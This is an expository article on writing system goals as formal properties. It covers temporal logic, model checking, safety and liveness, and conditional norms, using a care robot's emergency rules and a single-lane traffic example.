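# Which system-level goals can be written as formal properties

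## What a formal property is and how it is checked

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system, such as a circuit, a program or a robot, behaves as its designers require. The designers write the requirement as a formula in a logic and describe the system as a mathematical model. A program then checks whether the model satisfies the formula. Engineers first used the method on hardware and communication protocols, where requirements are already close to mathematics. Researchers now also apply it to systems that follow rules about how to treat people, where much of the difficulty is in turning an outcome that everyone roughly understands, such as "nobody is left without help", into a formula.

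A care robot shows the problem on a small scale. The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) prototyped a mobile robot with an arm that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out. Its designers want it to protect the user's life and also to respect the user's autonomy. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give three of its rules:

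| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | if userOccupied is true, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | none |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | if humanAssents is false, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

Does a robot that obeys these rules protect life and autonomy? A verification tool cannot take the question in that form.

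The rules themselves are already fairly exact. In the designers' rule language, R2 reads "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". The word after "when" is the trigger, an event that puts the rule into force. "Within" sets a deadline. R1 and R3 also contain the word "unless", which introduces an exception, a condition under which the rule gives way, and the exception may carry a response of its own. In R3 that response is severe: if the user does not assent, the duty to call turns into a ban on calling. The designers chose assent as a measurable stand-in for autonomy. (The paper's discussion of R3 puts the ban at three minutes, though its table prints four.)

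*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule language a precise meaning. An obligation to do something within *t* minutes holds if the event occurs at some moment from the trigger up to and including minute *t*. A ban holds if the event never occurs in that interval. The robot evaluates the exception only once, at the trigger. Under R3, if a user refuses help at the moment of the fall, the ban therefore stays in force even if the user asks for help a minute later, when it still has three minutes to run.

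### States, traces and models

An atomic proposition is a basic statement, such as "a person is on the floor", that is either true or false at a given moment. A state assigns true or false to every atomic proposition. A trace is one possible history of the system, written as a sequence of states. For example, nobody is on the floor, then somebody is on the floor, then somebody is on the floor and the robot is calling.

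The model covers all the histories together. The Turing Lecture *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes it as a finite graph. Each node is a state, labelled with the atomic propositions that are true in it, and the arrows show which states can follow it. If the user might or might not fall in a given state, two arrows leave it. Every path from the starting state is a trace, so even a small graph with a loop represents infinitely many traces.

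To state requirements about traces, engineers commonly use linear temporal logic, or LTL. It grew out of work by Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who was interested in programs such as operating systems, which keep running and respond to requests and for which halting is abnormal. A care robot is a system of this kind. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

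| Operator | True at a position in the trace when | Formula about the robot | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true there and at every later position | G(informing → ¬occupied) | The robot never announces a meal while the user is occupied |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true there or at some later position | F informing | At some point the robot announces a meal |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at the next position | G(smoke → X calling) | One step after the smoke alarm goes off, the robot is calling support |
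| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that | ¬calling U assents | The robot does not call until the user assents |

F and G can be defined using U. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018, in Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*). A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position, and a model satisfies a formula if all its traces do.

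The "until" row is easy to misread because φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. On a trace where the user never assents and the robot never calls, ¬calling U assents is false, although most people would say that the robot had behaved properly. A designer who only wants to rule out calls before assent has to write (¬calling U assents) ∨ G ¬calling.

LTL also has no clock. Pnueli deliberately left out whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. A deadline can still be expressed by counting steps. If each step of the model lasts one minute, R2 becomes G(smoke → (calling ∨ X calling ∨ X X calling)). This is workable for a two-minute deadline, but a two-hundred-minute deadline would make the formula tediously long.

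### What a model checker does

A model checker takes a model and a formula and reports whether the formula holds, meaning that the model satisfies it. If the formula does not hold, most checkers also return a counterexample, a trace of the model on which the formula is false.

The checker works by search. For a formula such as G(informing → ¬occupied), it can explore every state reachable from the start, looking for one in which the robot is informing an occupied user. If it finds one, the path to that state is the counterexample. For "after every fall the robot eventually calls", the checker looks for a fall followed by a cycle of states that the system could repeat forever without calling, because no single state can show that the call never comes.

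Because the search is exhaustive, a result of "holds" covers every trace of the model, which no amount of testing could do. But a system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states to search, so ten components with five states each can have almost ten million. Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion and consider it the field's main technical obstacle. The time to check an LTL formula can also grow exponentially with the formula's length, but formulas are usually short.

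Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a counterexample with a design for the robot in which the engineers have inadvertently given finishing the current task priority over emergencies. The checker compares a model of this design with R3 and returns this history. Meal time arrives, the user is not occupied, and the robot announces the meal. A minute later it starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to establish that the user assents and call for support. The call comes five minutes after the fall, but R3 allows only four. The same trace complies with R1, since the robot announced the meal at once. The engineers learn which rule their design breaks and what sequence of events breaks it, so they know where to look for the fault.

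### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. This is a trace property, meaning that each trace can be judged without comparing it with others. Two kinds of trace property behave very differently in practice.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, if a trace violates the property, then some finite opening part of it cannot be continued into any trace that satisfies the property. "The robot never announces a meal while the user is occupied" is a safety property, because nothing the robot does after one such announcement can undo the violation.

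A liveness property, such as "after every fall the robot eventually calls", requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. A finite observation can therefore never reveal a violation of a liveness property, although it can always reveal a violation of a safety property (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023, *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*).

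Many properties combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part of the "until" formula is that no call comes before assent. The liveness part, which the designer probably did not intend, is that assent eventually comes.

A pure liveness property is almost worthless to a person on the floor, since a robot that calls for help after a week satisfies it. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) observes that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, because time passes whatever the system does. If two minutes pass after a smoke alarm without a call, R2 is violated, and nothing the robot does later can change that. The robot's log can therefore show whether R2 was violated, which it could not do if R2 only required a call "eventually".

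### Rules with a condition and a deadline

R2 and both halves of R3 have a form that recurs throughout research on rule-governed systems. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) studies how hard it is to find such rules from recorded behaviour, which requires an exact definition of what breaks a rule. The paper writes a conditional rule as a triple of a condition (C), what is obligatory (O) or prohibited (P), and a deadline (D). Each is a statement that is true or false in a state.

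- A trace breaks an obligation if C is true in some state, D is true in that state or a later one, and O is true in no state from the first to the second, both included.
- A trace breaks a prohibition if C is true in some state, P is true in that state or a later one, and D is true in no state strictly between the two.

R2 becomes a rule with the condition "the smoke alarm has just gone off", the obligation "the robot is calling", and the deadline "two minutes have passed since the alarm". R3 becomes two rules. If the robot has just found a person on the floor who assents, it must call within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call in that time.

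The deadline here is a condition on states and doesn't measure time, so whoever builds the model has to include a timer. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example of what happens without one. Suppose the trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) is acceptable and the trace (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) is not. No conditional rule can separate them, because rules of this form can't express that s₁ lasted twice as long. If s₁ is "a person is on the floor", that difference may be exactly what the rule needs to capture.

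Small choices in such definitions can also change the result of a check. Suppose the robot calls, against the user's wishes, at exactly the four-minute mark. This breaks the prohibition under both the 2021 definition and the interval that Feng and colleagues use. In the earlier survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, who also worked on the 2021 paper, a prohibited act in the state where the deadline arrives is not a violation. Neither convention is wrong, but a checker can return "holds" under one and a counterexample under the other.

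### The goal, the formula and the rules

The goal, the formula and the rules are easy to confuse. The goal is what the designers want, stated in ordinary language, such as "a user who falls and needs help gets it". The formula is a condition on traces that stands in for the goal, such as "whenever a person on the floor does not respond, the robot calls within four minutes". The rules are instructions to the robot that are meant to achieve the goal.

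If the user is unconscious, the robot can obey all three rules while the formula is false. An unconscious user cannot assent, so the exception in R3 applies and the robot must not call for four minutes. After that the ban lapses, but no rule requires a call, so the user can be left without help. Calinescu and colleagues report this fault themselves and amend R3 to remove it. The formula can also be true when the goal is not met, for example if the robot calls on time and nobody answers.

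"Verified" can therefore refer to different checks. One compares the robot's design with its rules, as in the counterexample about the ingredients. Another determines whether obeying the rules is enough to make the formula true. For this check, Feng and colleagues treat a rule set as the set of all traces it allows. The rule set is insufficient if it allows any trace containing behaviour the designers want to prevent, and over-restrictive if it allows no trace containing a behaviour they want to keep possible. In one of their examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The designers would like it to stay for at least 30 minutes after the fall. Each rule looks harmless alone, but together they require the robot to leave by minute 25, so no allowed trace gives the designers what they want.

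No comparable check shows that the formula matches the goal, because the goal is not a mathematical object. Alpern and Schneider faced this difficulty when they defined safety and liveness. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that such definitions are correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. Instead, they argued from examples and from the simplicity of the mathematics. Designers who write a formula for "gets help" face the same difficulty with a much less precise concept.

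### Why some goals are hard to write down

Sometimes a goal has a form that the chosen logic cannot express. A system satisfies an LTL formula only if every one of its traces does, so LTL cannot express that the system can always be restarted, which requires only that some path to a restart exists from every state it can reach. "The user can still call the robot off at any moment" has the same structure. In his part of the Turing Lecture, Sifakis lists privacy among the requirements for which the field had no rigorous formalism in 2009, and *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says there may still be whole classes of properties that existing specification languages cannot express.

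In other cases the logic is adequate, but the terms in the property are not defined clearly enough. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes human values as ambiguous, plural and dependent on context, and proposes recording them as explicit goals before deriving rules from them. This makes disagreements visible early, but it does not settle whether a nod from a confused user makes humanAssents true.

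Exceptions cause trouble even when every word is clear. R3 has one exception, which needed its own exception once someone considered an unconscious user. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they list as an open problem the lack of a criterion for when to stop adding exceptions.

Finally, the outcome may depend on things outside the model. In a traffic example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, the designers want no collisions, but they cannot simply issue that as a rule because no single driver directly controls whether a collision happens. The ALMI robot controls whether it places a call but not whether an ambulance comes. If the model leaves out the ambulance, it has no state in which help arrives and no atomic proposition for writing that help should arrive.

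## Goals about outcomes that no agent controls

When a goal depends on things the agents do not control, such as an ambulance or other drivers, it helps to identify whom or what the goal is about and which parts of it the agents control before choosing a logic. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a scheme for this.

### The world, the machine and the requirement

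Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the scheme in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls that basic issues such as control had puzzled them, and they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood those issues better.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which engineers build, from the environment, the part of the world in which people will judge the machine's effects. The two overlap in shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. In a lift, switching on the motor is a shared event that the machine controls, and a floor sensor turning on is a shared state that the environment controls. A passenger giving up and walking away is an event in the environment only, and the machine has no access to it.

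The scheme then uses three kinds of statement:

- The requirement R is a condition on the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about, such as "when someone presses the button, the lift comes to that floor".
- W is what holds in the world whatever the machine does, such as "if the motor is switched on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds". (Jackson writes E, for environment.)
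- The specification S is a condition on shared phenomena alone, which the machine can satisfy by itself.

The engineers have done their job when W, S ⊢ R, meaning that R follows logically from W and S, without further knowledge of the world. If the argument needs another fact, that fact belongs in W.

Jackson also says that each part of S, in its final form, must require the machine either to cause some event within a certain time whenever a condition holds, or not to permit the event while the condition holds. The machine must control the event and be able to evaluate the condition from past shared phenomena. The robot's rules have almost the same form, with their triggers, required or forbidden responses, and deadlines.

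For the robot, R is the goal "a user who falls and needs help gets it" (this R is unrelated to the labels R1 to R3). The rules can constrain only S, because the robot can only call or not call. W must therefore include the assumptions that the robot's sensors register a person on the floor whenever there is one, the telephone connection works, somebody answers, and the ambulance crew can find the home and get in. R2 is triggered by an alarm signal that the robot receives directly, whereas R3, as worded, is triggered by a fact about the world that the robot can only infer. A designer who checks R3 on a model in which HumanOnFloor is true exactly when someone is on the floor has included perfect perception in W, perhaps without noticing.

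Some requirements can be written formally even though no specification S can satisfy them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to formalise, but ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do it. The customer has to change the equipment or give up the requirement.

### From "no collisions" to rules for drivers

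Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a speed limit can be a rule for drivers, because they control their own speed, but "not colliding" cannot. A speed limit alone does not entail that nobody collides, though, and deriving that conclusion takes a surprising number of additional facts even for a very simple road.

Suppose the road is one-way with a single lane, and the designers issue two rules:

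1. Never drive faster than 100 km/h.
2. When the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 83 metres, do not speed up, start braking hard within one second, and keep braking until the gap is 83 metres again or you have stopped.

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres in the second before braking starts. A car braking from speed *v* at a constant rate *b* stops after *v*²/(2*b*), so at 7 m/s² it needs another 55.1 metres, for a total of just under 83 metres. A driver who obeys both rules therefore stops before reaching the place where the vehicle ahead was when the gap became too small. That vehicle has not moved backwards, so the two do not touch. Vehicles on a single lane cannot collide in any other way, so no collisions occur.

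Besides the two rules, the argument uses the facts in the following table. The table's middle column follows the classification in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*. A domain property holds by natural law. A domain hypothesis also describes the world, but may sometimes be false. An expectation prescribes behaviour for someone the machine cannot compel.

| Fact | Kind | How it could fail |
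|---|---|---|
| Stopping from speed *v* at a constant rate *b* takes *v*²/2*b* | Domain property | It cannot |
| Every vehicle's brakes take off at least 7 m/s each second | Domain hypothesis | Rain, ice, worn brakes, a heavy load |
| A vehicle can only collide with the one ahead | Domain hypothesis | Someone drives the wrong way |
| No vehicle moves backwards | Domain hypothesis | A truck rolls back on a slope |
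| Drivers can tell their speed and the gap | Domain hypothesis | Fog, a faulty speedometer |
| Vehicles join only at the start, at least 83 metres behind the last one | Expectation | A car pulls out of a side road |
| Drivers obey both rules | Expectation | A driver in a hurry prefers to pay the fine |

The last row depends on where the designers draw the boundary of the machine. If the designers' own software drives all the vehicles, obedience is part of S and a model checker can examine it. With human drivers, obedience is part of W, and a fine makes it more likely but does not guarantee it.

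Rule 2 specifies how the following driver must respond to a shrinking gap because that response is all the driver controls. A rule to "always keep 83 metres from the vehicle ahead" would have the same defect as "do not collide", because the driver ahead could cause a violation by braking.

Designers can remove some assumptions from W, but others may remain. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of traffic lights. Lights that never show green in both directions prevent collisions at a crossing only if drivers behave legally and cars work. To avoid relying on those assumptions, they suggest steel walls that pop up on red, or lights that control the cars by radio. The argument still depends on working hardware and a power supply. They add that if R cannot be proved, then R is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers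 have assumed too little about the environment. Of the possible repairs, adding an assumption is the easiest on paper, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

The two rules are also too strict in a traffic jam, where cars at walking pace would have to stay 83 metres apart. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn about rules that achieve the objective but restrict the agents unnecessarily. A gap that depended on speed would be better, but harder to state and to obey. Obeying a rule can even defeat a goal. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) describe a 10-kilometre road with a limit of 15 km/h, whose designers want no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A driver who keeps to the limit needs at least 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 20 km/h, one of the revisions they consider, makes a 30-minute trip legal.

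### Refining goals and looking for obstacles

KAOS, the method van Lamsweerde and Letier use in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, is a systematic way of getting from a goal to something an agent can do. Engineers split the goal into subgoals that together are sufficient for it, and keep splitting until each remaining subgoal concerns only states that a single agent controls, so that agent can take responsibility for it. A subgoal assigned to the software becomes a requirement on it, while one assigned to a person or device in the environment becomes an assumption, which in general nobody can enforce. When the goals are formal, each split requires a proof that the subgoals entail the parent goal.

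Their main example is an ambulance service. Its goal is to mobilise, within three minutes of every call about an incident, an ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. They split this into filing the incident, allocating an ambulance and mobilising it. All of this belongs to W for the care robot, but it is the ambulance service's own goal, so the robot's designers could look for evidence of how often the service meets it instead of just assuming that help comes.

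Often the agent cannot observe the condition that matters. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. Software cannot observe what the driver wants, so the engineers use the driver pressing the accelerator instead. They then replace that condition with rising engine speed, and rising engine speed with the value of a variable that the software can read. For each replacement, W must include the fact that the two conditions occur together.

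Obstacle analysis looks for ways in which such facts and goals can fail. An obstacle to a goal G is a condition O that could occur and that, together with W, entails that G is false. To find one, the engineers negate a statement in the argument, ask what could make the negation true, and repeat this until they reach causes whose likelihood an expert can judge. For example, switching on the air conditioning raises the engine speed even when nobody is pressing the accelerator. This is very likely on a hot day, so the handbrake could come off when nobody intends to drive away. The engineers might have the software ignore rises caused by the air conditioning, or give the driver a button.

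Van Lamsweerde also mentions an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The serious incident that followed may have resulted from assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when it is aquaplaning. Software derived correctly from such an assumption can still be dangerous.

On the single-lane road, the statement about brakes is the obvious one to negate. If a wet surface halves the braking rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes 138 metres, and the 83-metre gap is no longer enough. Rain is too common to ignore, so the designers need another rule, such as a limit of 75 km/h in the wet, which brings the stopping distance back to 83 metres. Van Lamsweerde and Letier list other responses to an obstacle, including weakening the goal, adding a goal that limits the damage, and giving the task to a different agent. They recommend doing this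 early, while the engineers can still choose what to automate.

### Goals that are met to a degree

Goals such as "traffic flows well" and "the robot respects the user's autonomy" have no obvious point at which they become true. Requirements engineers call these soft goals. They assess how much each lower-level goal helps or hinders a soft goal, and describe the soft goal as "satisficed", or met well enough, rather than satisfied.

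A model checker of the kind described so far needs a condition that is true or false, so the designers have to pick a threshold. For example, they could replace "traffic flows well" with "no car spends more than 35 minutes on the road". This makes the goal checkable, but it counts a 34-minute trip as a success and a 36-minute trip as a failure, although hardly anyone cares about the difference. The designers may also get a system in which every trip takes 34 minutes, which satisfies the formula but may not be what they had in mind.

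A goal could instead require that a condition hold in at least, say, 95% of cases. Van Lamsweerde notes that it then becomes much more complicated to argue that specifications satisfy requirements, and that engineers had little support for doing so when he wrote. If each trace records one vehicle's trip, no single trace can show whether 95% of vehicles arrived on time.

### Learning a rule from labelled traces

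Sometimes people can recognise a bad outcome but can't define it, or can define it but don't know which behaviour leads to it. Dell'Anna and colleagues propose a fallback for such cases, in which someone labels recorded traces as good or bad and a program searches for a rule that separates them. For example, if all the collisions in the data happened at very high speeds, the rule might be a speed limit.

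For a prohibition, the input is a finite set of atomic propositions and a finite set of finite traces, each labelled good or bad. The problem is to decide whether a condition, a prohibited state and a deadline can be written with those propositions so that every bad trace breaks the resulting rule and no good trace does. The problem for obligations is the same, with an obligatory state in place of the prohibited one.

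Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Here the program only has to run the proposed rule over the traces. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

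The proof for prohibitions turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a set of labelled traces. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has three parts, as in "x or not-y or z". The construction uses two states, *s* and *t*, plus two states for each variable, *u* for "true" and *v* for "false".

- The trace (*s*, *t*) is bad, while *s* alone and *t* alone are good. Any rule that fits must therefore have *s* as its condition and prohibit *t*.
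- The trace (*s*, *v*, *u*, *t*) is good. Only a deadline between *s* and *t* can excuse the *t*, so at least one of *u* and *v* must be a deadline state.
- The trace (*s*, *v*, *t*, *s*, *u*, *t*) is bad, so *u* and *v* cannot both be deadline states.
- Each clause becomes a good trace that runs from *s* to *t* through the states for its three parts. One of these must be a deadline state.

The deadline thus sets every variable to true or false, and the clause traces are good only if that assignment makes every clause true. A few more short traces prevent *u* and *v* from being used as conditions or prohibited states. A fitting rule exists exactly when all the clauses can be true at once, so a fast method for finding rules would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

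Designers often already have a rule that people accept and want to change it as little as possible. In the worst case, this is no easier than finding any rule that fits the traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume a measure of distance between rules and ask whether a rule within distance *m* of the old one fits the traces. A fixed set of propositions allows only finitely many different rules, so a large enough *m* includes them all. The question then becomes whether any rule fits, which they have already shown to be NP-complete.

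For some sets of traces, no rules can separate the good traces from the bad ones. Take the earlier pair, with (s₁, s₂, s₃) good and (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃) bad, and suppose that the bad trace breaks some prohibition. Then the condition holds at one position, the prohibited state occurs there or later, and no deadline falls in between. Merging the two copies of s₁ gives the good trace. It keeps the order of the states and puts no new state between the condition and the prohibited state, so the good trace breaks the prohibition too. The good trace also breaks any obligation that the bad trace breaks, because the deadline still arrives and the obligatory state is still missing. Using several rules does not help, since the bad trace would have to break at least one of them and the good trace would break that one as well. Swapping the labels doesn't help either, because the shorter trace is the last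 three states of the longer one, so the longer trace breaks every rule that the shorter one breaks.

If s₁ is "a person is on the floor", adding a proposition such as "the person has been there for more than one step" would make the two copies of s₁ different states, so a rule could separate the traces. The failure comes from the vocabulary, so more data of the same kind would not fix it.

A rule can also fit too easily. Suppose every bad trace contains at least one state that occurs in no good trace. A rule that prohibits exactly those states fits perfectly, but it may only list incidental details of the bad traces, with prohibitions such as "do not be at kilometre 3 at exactly 83 km/h with a truck 12 metres ahead". The more detailed the vocabulary, the easier such a rule is to find. A perfect fit to a finite sample shows only that the rule agrees with the labels on those traces. The labels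 may still be wrong, the rule may misclassify new traces, and obeying it may not bring about the goal.

### An experiment with simulated traffic

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, look for a rule that fits the labelled traces better than the current one, without requiring a perfect fit. Their program starts with the rule in force, a prohibition such as "a car that enters kilometre 2 may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7". It makes the condition, the prohibited state and the deadline more or less specific, using propositions from the recorded traces. It then picks the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces where the rule and the label agree.

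The test used a simulated 10-kilometre highway with cars and trucks. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the speed rule in force and the rest ignored it. In each of 100 simulations, 1,500 vehicles drove the road under one randomly chosen rule, and each trip produced a trace of ten states, one per kilometre. A trip was labelled good if the vehicle's CO₂ emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds. The program received only the labels, not these criteria.

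| Traces used to score the rules | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| The traces used for the revision | 54% | 78% |
| A quarter of the traces, held back from the revision | 53% | 78% |
| New traces from a simulation with no rule in force | 50% | 59% |

(These are average accuracies for revisions that could change the rule in any direction. The paper's conclusion gives gains of about 30% and 13%, which do not match its tables.)

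The original rules were a weak starting point. About 52.5% of the trips were good, so a rule that nobody ever broke would have scored about as well. The choice among candidates also mattered, since a candidate picked at random averaged only 51% accuracy. However, accuracy is a crude guide. In at least one simulation, 89% or more of the trips were bad, so a rule that every trip broke would have scored at least 89% without telling drivers anything useful.

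The last row of the table is the most informative. The held-back traces were not a demanding test, because they came from the same simulations, with drivers responding to the same rule. When the drivers faced no rule, most of the improvement disappeared, which Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable with rules of this kind, because emissions also depend on acceleration, which a speed limit does not regulate.

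They also revised pairs of rules, one for speed and one for distance. Revising each rule separately raised its average accuracy from 50% to 74%. Choosing the pair together, using a score that is higher when bad trips break both rules, raised that score from 47% to 68%. But it is usually enough for a bad trip to break one rule, as long as good trips break neither. By that standard, the paper's average counts imply that revising the rules separately classifies about 80% of trips correctly, while choosing them together classifies about 74% correctly. Which method looks better depends on what the designers count as success, so they face the same problem of defining the goal when they choose a score.

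The experiment scored the revised rules without putting them into force, using trips that drivers had made under the old rule or under none. But a new rule changes how people drive. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. Suppose a very strict speed limit causes a jam. Every driver obeys it and every trip is bad, so the program can learn only that the rule permits bad trips. It then makes the limit even stricter, although the right change would be to raise it.

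The program cannot detect this because it has no information about why a trip is bad. Dell'Anna and colleagues accept that they cannot generate provably correct revisions without such causal knowledge. A designer who wants a proof can still use the learned rule as a candidate, but has to supply W and derive the goal from it, as in the argument about the 83-metre gap.

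## Choosing a logic that can express the goal

Once the designers know which facts a goal depends on, they need a logic to write it in. LTL is the usual starting point, but it cannot express some ordinary goals. To find out whether LTL can express a particular goal, it helps to ask what an inspector with complete information would have to look at to decide whether the robot meets it.

- If the inspector can judge each trace separately, LTL or an automaton will usually do.
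- If the inspector also needs to know what else could have happened at each moment, the goal needs a branching-time logic.
- If the inspector has to put several traces side by side, the goal is a hyperproperty and needs a logic such as HyperLTL.
- If the inspector needs to know how likely something is, how often it happens on average or who can bring it about, the goal needs a logic with probabilities, averages or strategies.

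This procedure assumes that every atomic proposition is either true or false, and that the goal concerns what happens rather than what ought to happen.

### Goals about one trace

"If a person on the floor does not respond, the robot calls within four minutes" is a goal about single traces. With one-minute steps, it becomes G((floor ∧ ¬responds) → F≤4 calling), where F≤4 calling means that the robot is calling now or at one of the next four steps.

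Hans Kamp proved that LTL is exactly as expressive as first-order logic over points in time, as Finkbeiner and Zimmermann explain in *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016). In that logic, designers can write "for every moment x" and "there is a moment y", state which atomic propositions are true at x and y, and state which moment comes first. If they can rephrase their goal in this way, an LTL formula for it exists.

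LTL cannot express some simple goals. Suppose the robot must check on a sleeping user at every second step, starting with step 1, and may also check at other times. Pierre Wolper showed in the early 1980s that no LTL formula expresses this goal. The obvious formula, check ∧ G(check → X X check), is too strict because one extra check at step 4 would also require checks at steps 6, 8, 10 and so on.

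No other LTL formula expresses this goal either. If the robot checks at every step except one, and more than *n* checks come before the gap, then moving the gap later doesn't change whether an LTL formula with *n* occurrences of X is true. A formula with fewer than 99 X's therefore has the same truth value on a trace where the robot skips only step 100, which is allowed, and on a trace where it skips only step 101, which is forbidden. A formula with more X's has the same problem at later steps.

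A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a trace step by step, can express the goal easily. It needs two states, "check required" and "check optional", and switches between them at every step. Another solution is to add quantifiers over atomic propositions to LTL, which gives quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL):

∃odd. odd ∧ G(odd ↔ X ¬odd) ∧ G(odd → check)

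This formula is true if someone could mark alternate steps, starting with the first, so that the robot checks at every marked step. According to *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025), QPTL can express every regular trace property, meaning any that a finite automaton can recognise, and it remains decidable. Engineers can often avoid the new logic by adding a proposition, odd, to the model, as they would add a timer, and making it true at alternate steps, starting with the first. The LTL formula G(odd → check) is then enough.

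### Goals about what could still happen

"Help can always still be called" is a different kind of goal. It requires that the robot can call for help at every point, whatever has happened so far, even if it never does.

Computation tree logic, or CTL, can express this. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to write the goals of systems governed by rules. Each temporal operator in CTL starts with A, meaning all paths from the current state, or E, meaning at least one. EF calling is true in a state if some path from there reaches a call. AG φ is true if φ is true in every state the system can reach from the current one, so the goal is AG EF calling.

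To see that LTL cannot express this goal, compare two robots:

- The hesitant robot has two states, "idle" and "calling". When idle, it can stay idle or start calling. After calling, it becomes idle again.
- The mute robot has only the state "idle" and stays there forever.

The hesitant robot satisfies AG EF calling because it can always start calling, even if it never does. The mute robot does not satisfy it. Suppose some LTL formula φ expressed the goal. Then φ would be true of the hesitant robot, and so true on all its traces, including the one where it stays idle forever. But that is the mute robot's only trace, so φ would be true of the mute robot too, which contradicts the assumption that φ expresses the goal.

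This argument relies only on the fact that a system satisfies an LTL formula when each of its traces does. The same is true of automata and QPTL, so they cannot express the goal either. It also follows that a new ban that only removes traces cannot make a true trace property false, but it can make AG EF calling false by removing the paths that lead to a call.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such goals modal because they concern what is possible as well as what occurs. They also argue that modal goals can protect against errors in a simulator. A robot trained in a simulator never to enter an unsafe state may go too close to danger in a real home if the simulator understates the risks. Instructing the robot never to enter a state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors.

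Engineers can still handle a modal goal in LTL, one model at a time. They compute the states from which a call is reachable, add a proposition canCall that is true in exactly those states, and check G canCall. The labels are right only for that model. If an amendment closes off a path to a call and nobody recomputes the labels, the robot can pass the check without meeting the goal. Skalse and Abate prove something similar for reward functions, the numerical scores from which many agents learn. For each modal task and each environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the agent's possible ways of behaving as the task does. No single reward function does so in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

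AG EF may also be weaker than what the designers want. Huang and colleagues compare AG(request → EF served), which requires that every request can be served, with AG(request → AF served), which requires that every request is eventually served on every path. In their example, a producer makes one item at a time and two customers keep ordering it. A rule that forbids serving one of them makes both formulas false. Without any rule, the producer can always serve either customer, so the EF formula is true. But it may choose the same one every time, so the AF formula is false. No rule that depends only on who is waiting makes both formulas true. Making the producer take turns does, but this requires a record of whose turn it is. A care-home robot with two residents to serve could face the same problem.

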